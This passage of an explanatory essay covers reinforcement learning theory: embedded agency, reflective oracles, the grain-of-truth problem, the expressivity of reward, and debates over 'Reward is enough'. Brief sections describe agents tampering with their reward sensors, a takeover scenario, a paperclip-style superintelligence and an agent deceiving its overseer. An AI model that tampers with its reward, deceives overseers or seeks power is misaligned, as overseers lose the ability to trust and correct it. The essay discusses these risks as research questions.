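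Other work from this period looked at particular ways an embedded agent can fail. The abstract of Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) reports that when the environment can alter an agent's memory, only random behavior is optimal in some environments. For example, if a robot must open two doors but forgets each attempt, a fixed rule will always send it to the same door, while choosing by coin flip will eventually get both open. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an agent that treats its future selves as an ordinary part of the world. With a naive system of logic, it can put off an important task forever, because each day it concludes that a later version will do it. *Embedded Agency* adds that Emmy, while solving a problem, might create subsystems that pursue goals of their own and could become powerful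 enough to work against her.

### The grain-of-truth problem

AIXI's hypotheses are the computable environments. AIXI itself is incomputable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among them. Weakening the agent does not easily solve this, because an agent that plans optimally against a class of opponents usually has to be more powerful than any of them.

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with a probability for each strategy their opponents might use. The players' beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give positive probability to the strategies the opponents actually follow. In a known, infinitely repeated game, players who hold such beliefs and respond optimally to them converge to an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find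 a large class of strategies that also contains the optimal responses to beliefs about that class.

Small classes of strategies that contain the best response to any beliefs about their members are easy to find. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until a chosen step, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The class loses this property if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Several impossibility theorems suggested that large classes with the property might not exist.

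*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solves the problem with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?" The programs can also consult the oracle, which could lead to a paradox. Suppose T asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. A definite yes makes T output 0 and a definite no makes it output 1, so both answers are wrong.

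The oracle avoids a contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers yes half the time, T outputs 1 half the time, so the random answer is allowed. No other frequency works. For example, if the oracle answered yes 70% of the time, T would output 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle would have to answer no.

An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions. If they are worth 0.8 and 0.5, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.65, and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. It is, so the agent takes the first action. Ties were one of the obstacles to computing AIXI, but they cause no trouble here, because the oracle may answer at random when the actions are equally good.

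The optimal agent for the class of all programs with access to the oracle is therefore itself such a program, so every agent of this kind can include the others among its hypotheses. Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so an ordinary computer can approximate it.

An agent can play an unknown game badly even if the truth is among its hypotheses. Leike and colleagues give an example from matching pennies, in which the first player wins if two coins show the same side and the second wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by adapting, but both have dogmatic priors that lead them to expect disaster from any change. Agents that use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this. For any small margin, the probability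 that each agent plays within that margin of its best response approaches 1 in every computable game.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, correct and complete this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They say the 2016 version did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it concentrated on unknown games. They now prove convergence for Bayesian players in known repeated games and extend the oracle to more than two possible outputs.

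### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI predicts its percepts but chooses its actions without predicting them. A more direct way to embed it in its environment is to have it predict both, as one sequence produced by one universe. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) was the first detailed analysis.

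Their agent, *joint AIXI*, applies Solomonoff's universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. AIXI reweights hypotheses only by how well they predicted percepts, while joint AIXI also reweights them by how well they predicted the agent's own actions, even if those actions have no bearing on how the world works.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can prevent joint AIXI from learning an extremely simple environment, in which each percept is a copy of the action just taken. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never settles on this rule. The total probability it gives to the percepts it has seen shrinks to zero, while the total probability AIXI gives them stays above a fixed positive number.

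A small correction partly fixes the failure. The universal prior assigns some probability to programs that never produce another symbol, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. The correction rescales them to add up to 1. For example, if the prior gives 0.6 to a percept of 1, 0.2 to a percept of 0 and 0.2 to no percept, the first two become 0.75 and 0.25. With this change, joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether it can also learn to predict environments that involve chance is an open problem.

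The negative result assumes that an adversary picks an incomputable sequence of actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so the theorem does not show that it would behave badly. Wyeth and Hutter prefer the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle. Its hypotheses include its own behavior, so there is no reason to treat its actions as an adversary's. But this version still has unlimited time to compute, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve its own hardware.

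*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Its agents hold beliefs about *universes*, each describing an agent together with its environment. Reflective oracles make the class of universes wide enough to include all computable universes and the agents that reason about these universes. Several such agents can therefore predict one another consistently, which solves the grain-of-truth problem for agents that predict themselves.

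This has an unexpected effect on cooperation. Suppose describing the surroundings takes 100 bits and describing an agent takes 1,000. Describing a universe with two different agents then takes about 2,100 bits, while describing one with two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,100. A prior that favors short descriptions therefore gives far more weight to universes where the other agent is similar. As a result, the agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

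In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. If the second player cooperates with probability p, and the first player's choice doesn't change p, then cooperating yields the first player an average of 3p and defecting yields 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1. Defecting is always better by 1. An embedded agent instead considers the probability q that the other player will make the same choice it does. Cooperating then yields an average of 3q and defecting yields q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q, so the agent cooperates when q is above two-thirds. It therefore cooperates with an exact copy of itself, for which q is 1.

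Whether this is rational has long been disputed. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that I would be most pleased to learn I had taken, while *causal decision theory* counts only what the action causes, and my cooperation does not cause my twin's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the evidential view. It proves that its agents converge to playing nearly optimally given their own beliefs. This is a weaker result than convergence to a Nash equilibrium, because beliefs about actions that nobody takes can remain wrong.

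### What counts against reinforcement learning itself

Reward tampering is a problem for reinforcement learning in general, even without a universal prior or unlimited computing power. A Q-learning robot that happens to cover its lens and is rewarded for it will learn to do it again. Short-sightedness protects against the takeover that Cohen describes, but not against tampering that is easy and immediately rewarded, since the cleaning robot gains from the sticker at every discount factor. Sutton and Barto's boundary rule leaves it to the designer to prevent tampering. Agents that pursue goals without reward have the same problem if they judge success from their inputs.

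Destruction is easier to model. An engineer who knows that a button overwrites the robot's program can add a state in which every action earns zero reward, and an ordinary planner will then avoid the button. The formalism has trouble when the designer doesn't know about the button. No agent with a single life can learn from its own experience that something destroys it, so it has to rely on a good prior, a warning or what happened to other machines. AIXI's particular weakness is that its equation puts its computation where nothing in the environment can reach it, whereas a robot's designer at least knows that the robot has a battery.

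In its strict form, the grain-of-truth problem arises for agents that reason over a class of hypotheses and need the truth to be in that class. AIXI is the clearest case, but Kim and Lee's AIQI also needs a reflective oracle, even though it has no model of its environment. Q-learning doesn't specify such a class, but it faces a more practical version of the problem. Its convergence theorem assumes that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, and they don't when another agent is learning in the same world. Reflective oracles don't directly help with this, because they make idealised agents consistent with one another but don't reduce the computation any of them needs.

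## Which goals a reward signal can express, 2004 to 2026

Even if an agent cannot reach its reward device, its designer still has to choose the right reward. According to the reward hypothesis, every goal can be expressed by some reward. The argument that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build an intelligent machine depends on this hypothesis.

### What the hypothesis leaves open

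According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton proposed the hypothesis in 2004. Bowling and colleagues credit the wording to both Sutton and Michael Littman. The hypothesis is a single sentence, and every part of it needs interpretation.

- "all of what we mean by goals and purposes": A goal could be one best way to behave, or a ranking of everything that might happen. It could belong to the agent or to its designer.
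- "can be well thought of as": There is no stated test for whether a reward matches a goal.
- "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal": The signal is the reward. Later rewards may or may not count for less, and it is unclear how to compare two sums that both grow forever.

The hypothesis is trivially true on its narrowest interpretation, where a goal is a single deterministic policy, a case Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) consider in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. A reward can express this goal by giving 1 for each action the policy would choose and −1 for any other. The can robot would get 1 for searching on a high battery and for recharging on a low one. But its designer would already need to know the best policy, and the reward would treat all mistakes alike. On a low battery, waiting would score −1, the same as searching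 and risking a breakdown.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies
- a partial ordering of policies, in which she ranks some above others but need not compare every pair
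- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which could express a wish to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty

Alice may use only a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the reward captures it if all of those policies have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three forms of task, there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward captures.

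A small example shows why. Suppose a delivery robot goes back and forth between two corridors, A and B, and passes people on the left or on the right. Its owner doesn't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side in both corridors. There are four policies, LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter is the side in corridor A. Only LL and RR are acceptable. Write a(L) and a(R) for the rewards for each side in corridor A, and b(L) and b(R) for those in B. The robot starts in A and changes corridor at every step, so

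V(LL) = [a(L) + γb(L)] / (1 − γ²)

and the other values follow the same pattern. Adding them in pairs gives

V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)

because each side of the equation contains all four rewards once. Now suppose LL and RR both have the highest possible value, v. Then V(LR) and V(RL) add up to 2v, and since neither can exceed v, both must equal v. Any reward that makes the two consistent policies optimal therefore makes the mixed ones optimal too.

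Abel and colleagues use a version in which the agent must take different actions in the two states, which is the same problem with the action labels swapped in one state. They report that changing the discount factor or the dynamics would not help. The same problem arises for a robot on a grid whose task is to keep moving in one direction, no matter which.

In another, less troubling counterexample, Alice accepts one policy and rejects a second that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two, but Alice has little reason to care because both produce the same behaviour.

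Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is worth more than every unacceptable one. Rewards can express some tasks under this standard that they cannot under the stricter one. If the delivery robot's owner objects only to RR, a reward of 1 for passing on the left and 0 for passing on the right works. With γ = 0.9, LL is worth 10, LR about 5.3, RL about 4.7 and RR 0. The same-side task still cannot be expressed, because the values of LL and RR must have the same sum as those of LR and RL, which is impossible if LL and RR are each worth more than both mixed policies.

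### Finding the reward when there is one

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weight of each state and action is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to visit it. The statement that one policy beats another is therefore a linear inequality, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can handle many of these at once. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows:

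1. It lists the *fringe*, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. It calculates the expected visits for every policy in the set and the fringe.
3. It looks for rewards that make all acceptable policies equal in value and better than the whole fringe by some positive margin.
4. If the largest possible margin is zero, it reports that no Markov reward captures the task.

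The algorithm can ignore all other policies because a series of improvements, each in a single state, can turn any bad policy into an optimal one. The series has to pass through the fringe to enter the acceptable set, so the bad policy is no better than some policy in the fringe. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each acceptable one has only eight neighbours. For the delivery robot, the fringe is LR and RL, and the margin is zero.

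The algorithm runs in polynomial time if rewards can be any number. If Alice has to choose them from a finite list, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known. She also needs to know which environment Bob will work in, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both.

To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each experimental setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This is evidence that the failures also occur outside contrived cases, but it is weak evidence about how often a real designer would have a goal that no reward can express, because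 people don't choose their goals at random.

In another experiment, a Q-learning agent moved around a 4 × 3 grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. On 35% of moves it slipped sideways. Abel and colleagues accepted only two policies, and under both, an agent next to the fire never moved in a direction from which it could slip into it. With the algorithm's reward, the agent quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The comparison is biased towards the algorithm's reward, because the algorithm had computed it from those two policies.

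### Preferences in place of tasks

A reward that works in one environment may fail in another, so other researchers have asked what conditions a goal must meet for a reward to express it across environments. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *lotteries*, each of which assigns a probability to every possible history. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a number called utility. Their theorem assigns a utility to each complete outcome, but a reward function has to build up the utility of a history one step at a time, so the preferences must meet further conditions.

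In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silviu Pitis describes an agent that walks along a cliff forever, on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to some routes that change level. None of these utilities looks irrational, but no MDP with three states and a fixed discount factor can reproduce them all.

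Some made-up utilities show how this can happen. Suppose that one step on the high path followed by the middle path forever is worth 20, while two steps on the high path before the same drop are worth 30. With a fixed discount factor, the reward for a step along the high path must be (1 − γ) × 50, so

30 = (1 − γ) × 50 + γ × 20

and γ is 2/3. Now suppose that one step on the middle path followed by the low path forever is worth 80, and two steps are worth 72. Then

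72 = (1 − γ) × 0 + γ × 80

and γ is 0.9. No single discount factor fits both, but a factor of 2/3 on the high path and 0.9 on the middle one does. Pitis argues on such grounds for discount factors that depend on the state and action.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach an equivalent result by adding one condition to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four, and then examine two stricter conditions. In the table, t is one step, τ is whatever follows it, and u is the utility.

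| Condition | Utility of t followed by τ |
|---|---|
| *Memorylessness*: the past never affects which of two futures is better | r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) above 0 |
| *Additivity*: the past never affects how much better it is, either | r(t) + u(τ) |
| *Path-obliviousness*: only the first and last states matter | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

Chess is path-oblivious because a win counts the same however the player reached it, whereas figure skating is judged on the performance itself. If preferences are memoryless, each step needs two numbers, a reward and a multiplier for everything that follows. Only if preferences are additive can they be expressed as the plain sum of rewards in Sutton's reward hypothesis.

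### The five axioms

Bowling and colleagues make the whole reward hypothesis precise. They define a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over finite histories. One policy is better than another if, from some step onward, the designer always prefers the histories the first policy has produced so far. This rule can compare policies whose total rewards grow forever. For example, a robot that averages 1.8 cans per step is better than one that averages 1, because its total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead.

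The preferences must satisfy five axioms, the first four of which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. A, B and C stand for any lotteries.

1. *Completeness*: The designer prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. *Independence*: If she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when both carry the same chance of turning into C.
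4. *Continuity*: If she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: Every step t has a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that she is always indifferent between two gambles. One gives t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B. The other gives t followed by B with that probability, and otherwise A.

If γ(t) is 1, both gambles are coin flips, and the last axiom means that it doesn't matter which of the two futures follows step t. If γ(t) is 0.5, a future counts half as much when it follows t, so to compensate, the future after t is twice as likely as the other in each gamble.

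The familiar formula follows quickly. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. The two gambles have equal expected utility, so

u(t·A) / (1 + γ(t)) = [r(t) + γ(t)u(A)] / (1 + γ(t))

where t·A means t followed by A. Multiplying out gives

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

which is the return with a discount factor that can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward and discount function represent them in this way.

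The result also shows how to derive a reward from a designer's preferences. The designer's choices between gambles determine the utility u of each step t alone and of the same step twice in a row. The discount factor for that step is then γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. If one can is worth 1 and two in a row are worth 1.9, the discount factor is 0.9. A step with zero utility by itself needs a different comparison, because the formula would divide by zero.

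### At least one coffee, or exactly one

Suppose an office robot must bring its owner at least one coffee. A history is worth 1 if it contains a coffee and 0 if it doesn't, so the best lottery is the one with the highest chance of coffee. This goal satisfies all five axioms. Let c be a step on which the robot brings a coffee and n a step on which it does not. Once the robot has brought a coffee, later steps cannot change the value of the history, so u(c·h) = 1 for every later history h, which r(c) = 1 and γ(c) = 0 achieve. A step without coffee does not change the value of what follows, so r(n) = 0 and γ(n) = 1.

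If the owner wants exactly one coffee, a history with one is worth 1, and a history with none or several is worth 0. A single coffee is worth 1, so r(c) = 1 again. Two coffees are worth 0, which requires

0 = u(c·c) = r(c) + γ(c)u(c) = 1 + γ(c)

The discount factor would have to be −1, but the fifth axiom allows only values from 0 to 1. Allowing negative discount factors would not help, because three coffees would then be worth 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1 instead of 0. The owner prefers a coffee to nothing before the first one, but that preference reverses afterwards.

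The goal "at least one coffee" passes the five axioms but fails Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's memorylessness condition. Once the agent has had a coffee, all futures are equally good, but memorylessness requires the better of two futures to remain better after the coffee. Bowling and colleagues state that the two sets of axioms are equivalent if γ may exceed 1, but they assume in their proof that γ is above 0, so it does not cover this goal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) amends the condition to allow for terminal events, after which nothing makes a difference.

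### Rewards that depend on the whole history

The usual reply to examples like the second coffee is that the reward may depend on more than the present step. Suppose the state includes a counter that shows whether the owner has had zero, one or more coffees. A reward of 1 for the first coffee, −1 for the second and 0 for any later one adds up to 1 if there is exactly one coffee and to 0 otherwise. The delivery robot can similarly remember which side it last used and earn a reward for using it again.

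This works for any goal that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Let hₖ be the history after k steps, and give the agent the change in utility at each step:

reward at step k = u(hₖ) − u(hₖ₋₁)

When we add these rewards, everything cancels except the utility of the final history. Rewards like this make the fifth axiom unnecessary.

A history-based reward is much harder to learn. Abel and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. Even if each step records only whether there was a coffee, 20 steps allow about a million histories, whereas the counter has only three positions. The agent also needs to know what the counter shows. If only the designer can see it, an agent without a memory gets 1 for a coffee one time and −1 the next, and nothing it observes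 explains the difference.

The counter is small because somebody noticed that only the number of coffees matters. The reply therefore defends the reward hypothesis in these cases, but it turns the problem of choosing a reward into the problem of choosing states, which Sutton and Barto consider more art than science.

### Goals that break the other axioms

A longer memory does not help a reward signal express a goal that violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. In "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning", Abel and colleagues list the reward hypothesis as the third dogma, although they concede that it hardly deserves the name, since Sutton offered it as a hypothesis. They want researchers to know which goals they give up when they write down a reward, and to consider other ways of describing goals, but they do not ask them to abandon the hypothesis.

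Completeness excludes values that a person cannot compare. Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length. Similarly, a person may be unable to say whether a walk on the beach is better than breakfast, or how much happiness a given amount of justice is worth. Being unable to compare two things differs from being indifferent between them, because adding a dollar to one would settle the choice for an indifferent person but might not for someone who can't compare them.

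A designer with incomplete preferences can still pick a reward that agrees with the comparisons she has made. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that there is usually more than one way to complete her preferences. Each adds comparisons she never made, and the agent will act on them.

Independence excludes a common attitude to risk that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. The usual version has four gambles.

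| Gamble | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, and D to C, because the chances are nearly equal and the prize is larger. Preferring A to B means that

0.11u($1 million) > 0.10u($5 million) + 0.01u(nothing)

and preferring D to C means exactly the opposite, so no utility function fits both choices. Ordinary caution about money causes no such trouble. A reward that counts the second million for less than the first will make an agent avoid many gambles.

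Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality by separating a person's goals from their behaviour, since someone can pursue a consistent goal inconsistently. This is convincing for people who see the calculation and decide they made a mistake. But if a person stands by both choices because she cares about certainty itself, no reward over these outcomes can express her goal.

Goals that penalise variance can also violate independence. Suppose a designer scores each lottery by its average reward minus three times the variance. A coin flip between 0 and 1 scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, so she prefers a guaranteed 0 to a gamble that cannot do worse than 0. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always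 1. They trace the difficulty to the fifth axiom and resolve it by adding the earlier reward to the state. The agent can then follow the best policy, but the designer's full ranking of lotteries still violates independence.

Limits on averages have a similar effect. Suppose a robot has to collect as many cans as possible while breaking no more than one cup a day on average. A fast plan collects 10 cans a day and breaks 2 cups, and a careful plan collects 4 cans and breaks none. The careful plan is better because the fast one exceeds the limit. A coin flip between the two plans averages 7 cans and 1 broken cup, which is within the limit. The coin flip therefore ranks above the careful plan, although independence requires it to rank below.

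Such limits also make a robot's plans hard to defend as it carries them out. If the coin toss selects the fast plan, the robot breaks two cups, and the only justification is that the coin could have landed the other way. Bowling and colleagues think a goal should not depend on events that could have happened but didn't. They find this principle much harder to reject than the independence axiom.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that the drives of living things violate independence and continuity in this way, because each drive is a minimum to satisfy and no expected reward can represent such a minimum. Having several drives would not refute the reward hypothesis, since a fixed formula could combine them into one number. The paper's argument depends on applying the minimum to averages, but an animal with enough food on average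 can still starve in a bad week. If its goal is to survive, its chance of survival is an expected utility, so the objection no longer applies.

### Ranked rewards and other languages for goals

The continuity axiom rules out absolute priorities. If a fatal accident is infinitely worse than anything else, no gamble between a full bin of cans and an accident can be exactly as good as an empty bin, however unlikely the accident. Shakerinava and colleagues drop continuity and keep the other axioms. Building on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, they prove that the reward then becomes a list of numbers that the agent compares in order, the way a dictionary orders words letter by letter. When only one kind of outcome is infinitely bad, two numbers are enough. The agent compares the probability of safety first and uses expected reward only to break ties. It therefore prefers a plan with no risk and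 one can to a plan with a 0.1% risk of an accident and 1,000 cans.

Much of the ordinary theory still holds after this change. As long as the discount factors are below 1, a finite environment has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. With limits on averages, by contrast, an agent may have to choose at random, and its best policy may depend on where it starts.

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that ranked rewards are appropriate only when trade-offs are unacceptable, and that a single number may be enough in a known, fixed environment. For example, if a risky plan gains at most 10 points and raises the chance of an accident by at least 0.1 percentage points, an accident penalty of more than 10,000 points leads to the same choice as ranking safety first. Taken literally, a strict ranking can also make a robot useless. If every trip carries some tiny risk and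 staying in the dock carries none, a robot that ranks safety first will never collect a can.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward to a sentence and the preferences behind it to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different rewards can have the same meaning. Suppose a runner training for a marathon gives herself an extra point for each minute she takes off the previous day's time. Her best plan under this reward is to slow down one day and speed up the next, forever. If she also subtracts a point for each minute she loses, the cycle earns nothing. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved what general form such extra rewards must take to guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same.

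Abel and Ho list several languages that can express goals that Markov rewards cannot, including average reward, constraints and ranked rewards. Temporal logic can specify the order of events, such as fetching a cup before pouring the coffee. In 2025, Ávila Pires and colleagues covered goals such as keeping the return within a given range. But Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which underlies many existing planning and learning algorithms, so a designer who needs a richer language may have to give up some of these algorithms.

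## Systems trained on reward, from game players to language-model agents, 2013 to 2026

A single reward leaves out some goals, but algorithms that maximise one have produced some of the best-known results in AI, at first mostly in games. In 2013, a simple neural network learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). Its designers supplied the game score as the reward, combined successive frames so that the input would contain motion, and made each action last for several frames. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the last two settings. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, started from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games, but its designers gave it the exact rules, which it needed to search ahead, and a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. MuZero (2019) learned its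 own model for planning, though its designers still told it which moves were legal in the current position. All of these programs could practise in a simulator with a clear score. Silver and Sutton (2025) acknowledge in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that such agents did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world.

### Reward is enough

David Silver, who led the work on Go, expected the same method to achieve much more in a richer environment. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, propose that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Unlike the reward hypothesis, this proposal takes one reward as given and concerns the abilities that develop from pursuing it.

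Silver and colleagues think that the choice of reward matters little to whether intelligence emerges, since in a complex environment many different rewards would demand much the same abilities. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. Nobody needs to set perception, memory and social skill as separate goals, because a squirrel without them goes hungry. The reward can be as simple as 1 for every round pebble a robot collects. In a world as complicated as ours, doing really well at this might take an understanding of tides, the use of vehicles, the ability to persuade people to help, and eventually a pebble-collecting company.

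This is hard to dispute for a perfect maximiser in an environment that makes such demands. The can robot's environment, with its two battery levels, makes no such demands, so no amount of training there would produce language.

Building an intelligent machine this way also requires that a system learning by trial and error get reasonably close to the maximum reward. Silver and colleagues call this a conjecture and don't guarantee how much experience it would take. They accept that some knowledge must be present beforehand, since a newborn gazelle can't learn by experiment to run from lions. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, which was rewarded for winning at Go and learned openings, good shape and how to balance territory and influence. The same algorithm learned different skills in chess. They admit that these games are far narrower than anything an animal faces.

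Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and complained that its defenders mostly repeat that observed abilities are consistent with it. This is a fair criticism of the squirrel example, because one can explain any ability this way after the fact. It is less fair to the Go results, where researchers set one reward and the other skills appeared.

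Silver and colleagues also argued against relying on imitation, shortly before systems trained on human text came to dominate the field. They pointed out that a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester.

### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that maximising a single number could produce knowledge, imitation and the basic use of language, but argue that most real tasks involve several conflicting objectives. Silver and colleagues had suggested that a reward could represent these as a weighted combination.

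Choosing plans by a weighted sum of scores can rule out the best compromise. Suppose a kitchen robot has three plans, which its owner scores from 0 to 10 for cleanliness and for quiet. A noisy plan scores 10 and 0, doing nothing scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. With a weight of w on cleanliness and 1 − w on quiet, the plans are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, either the noisy plan or doing nothing is worth at least 5, so no weights will select the compromise, even if the owner would choose it.

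However, a single number can combine the two scores in ways other than a weighted sum. If the robot gets one reward at the end of the day, equal to the lower of the two scores, the compromise earns 4 and the other plans earn nothing. Strict priorities are a harder case, because they can require a ranked list of rewards.

Vamplew and colleagues have a better argument about what the agent learns. Suppose thorough cleaning produces 10 units of cleanliness and 6 of noise, and gentle cleaning produces 7 and 1. If the owner subtracts half the noise from the cleanliness, the plans are worth 7 and 6.5, so the robot should clean thoroughly. If a baby then arrives and the owner subtracts all the noise, they are worth 4 and 6, and the robot should clean gently. An agent that learned about cleanliness and noise separately can change its plan immediately, but one that learned only the totals, 7 and 6.5,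 has to learn again. Silver and colleagues allow an agent to learn from signals other than reward, so a single-reward agent could also keep separate estimates, but its objective doesn't require it to.

Vamplew and colleagues add that animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, which matter on different timescales. But these drives evolved through selection for one thing, reproductive success, so the example also gives some support to the case for a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an artificial agent might likewise develop internal rewards of its own, but think it more practical for designers to provide several from the start.

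Their other objection is about safety. The pebble collector resembles the machine in a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligence that is told to make paperclips, enslaves humanity and uses up every resource. *Reward is enough* presents the pebble story favorably and gives no guidance on which reward would be safe. Keeping the objectives separate would at least let an overseer see which trade-off the agent had made and adjust it, though Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseer.

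### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Like their opponents, Vamplew and colleagues assume that training on a reward produces an agent that tries to maximise it. Human evolution is a reason to doubt this, because it selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people care more about food, friends and love than about how many children they have.

Turner uses this comparison in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, on his website, TurnTrout. He starts from what a reward does inside a common type of training. In the simplest *policy-gradient* method, the change to the weights θ of a neural network after one attempt at a task is

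Δθ = α(R − b) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

The sum runs over the steps of the attempt. Each term is the direction to move the weights to make the action aₜ more likely after the history hₜ. R is the total reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and α is a small step size. If the attempt did better than average, the update makes all its actions more likely. If it did worse, the update makes them less likely. The reward is only a multiplier in this formula, and the network need not receive it as an input.

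In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. The robot isn't calculating how to get the button pressed, so there is no such calculation to strengthen. If the robot later learns what the button does, and by then cares about clearing away trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would retrain the robot to press buttons instead.

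One objection is that the convergence theorems guarantee an algorithm such as Q-learning will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, including any from pressing the button. Turner replies that these theorems require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Another objection is that training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the robot's target is the only red object in the room, training can't distinguish a robot that seeks the target from one that seeks red things.

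The argument is weaker if the robot presses the button by accident early in training, since the update will then make pressing more likely. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the consequences of pressing it. The designer has to take this precaution, as with the cleaning robot's sticker. Turner also says the argument doesn't apply to AIXI, but he doubts that training would produce anything like it.

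### The coin at the end of the level

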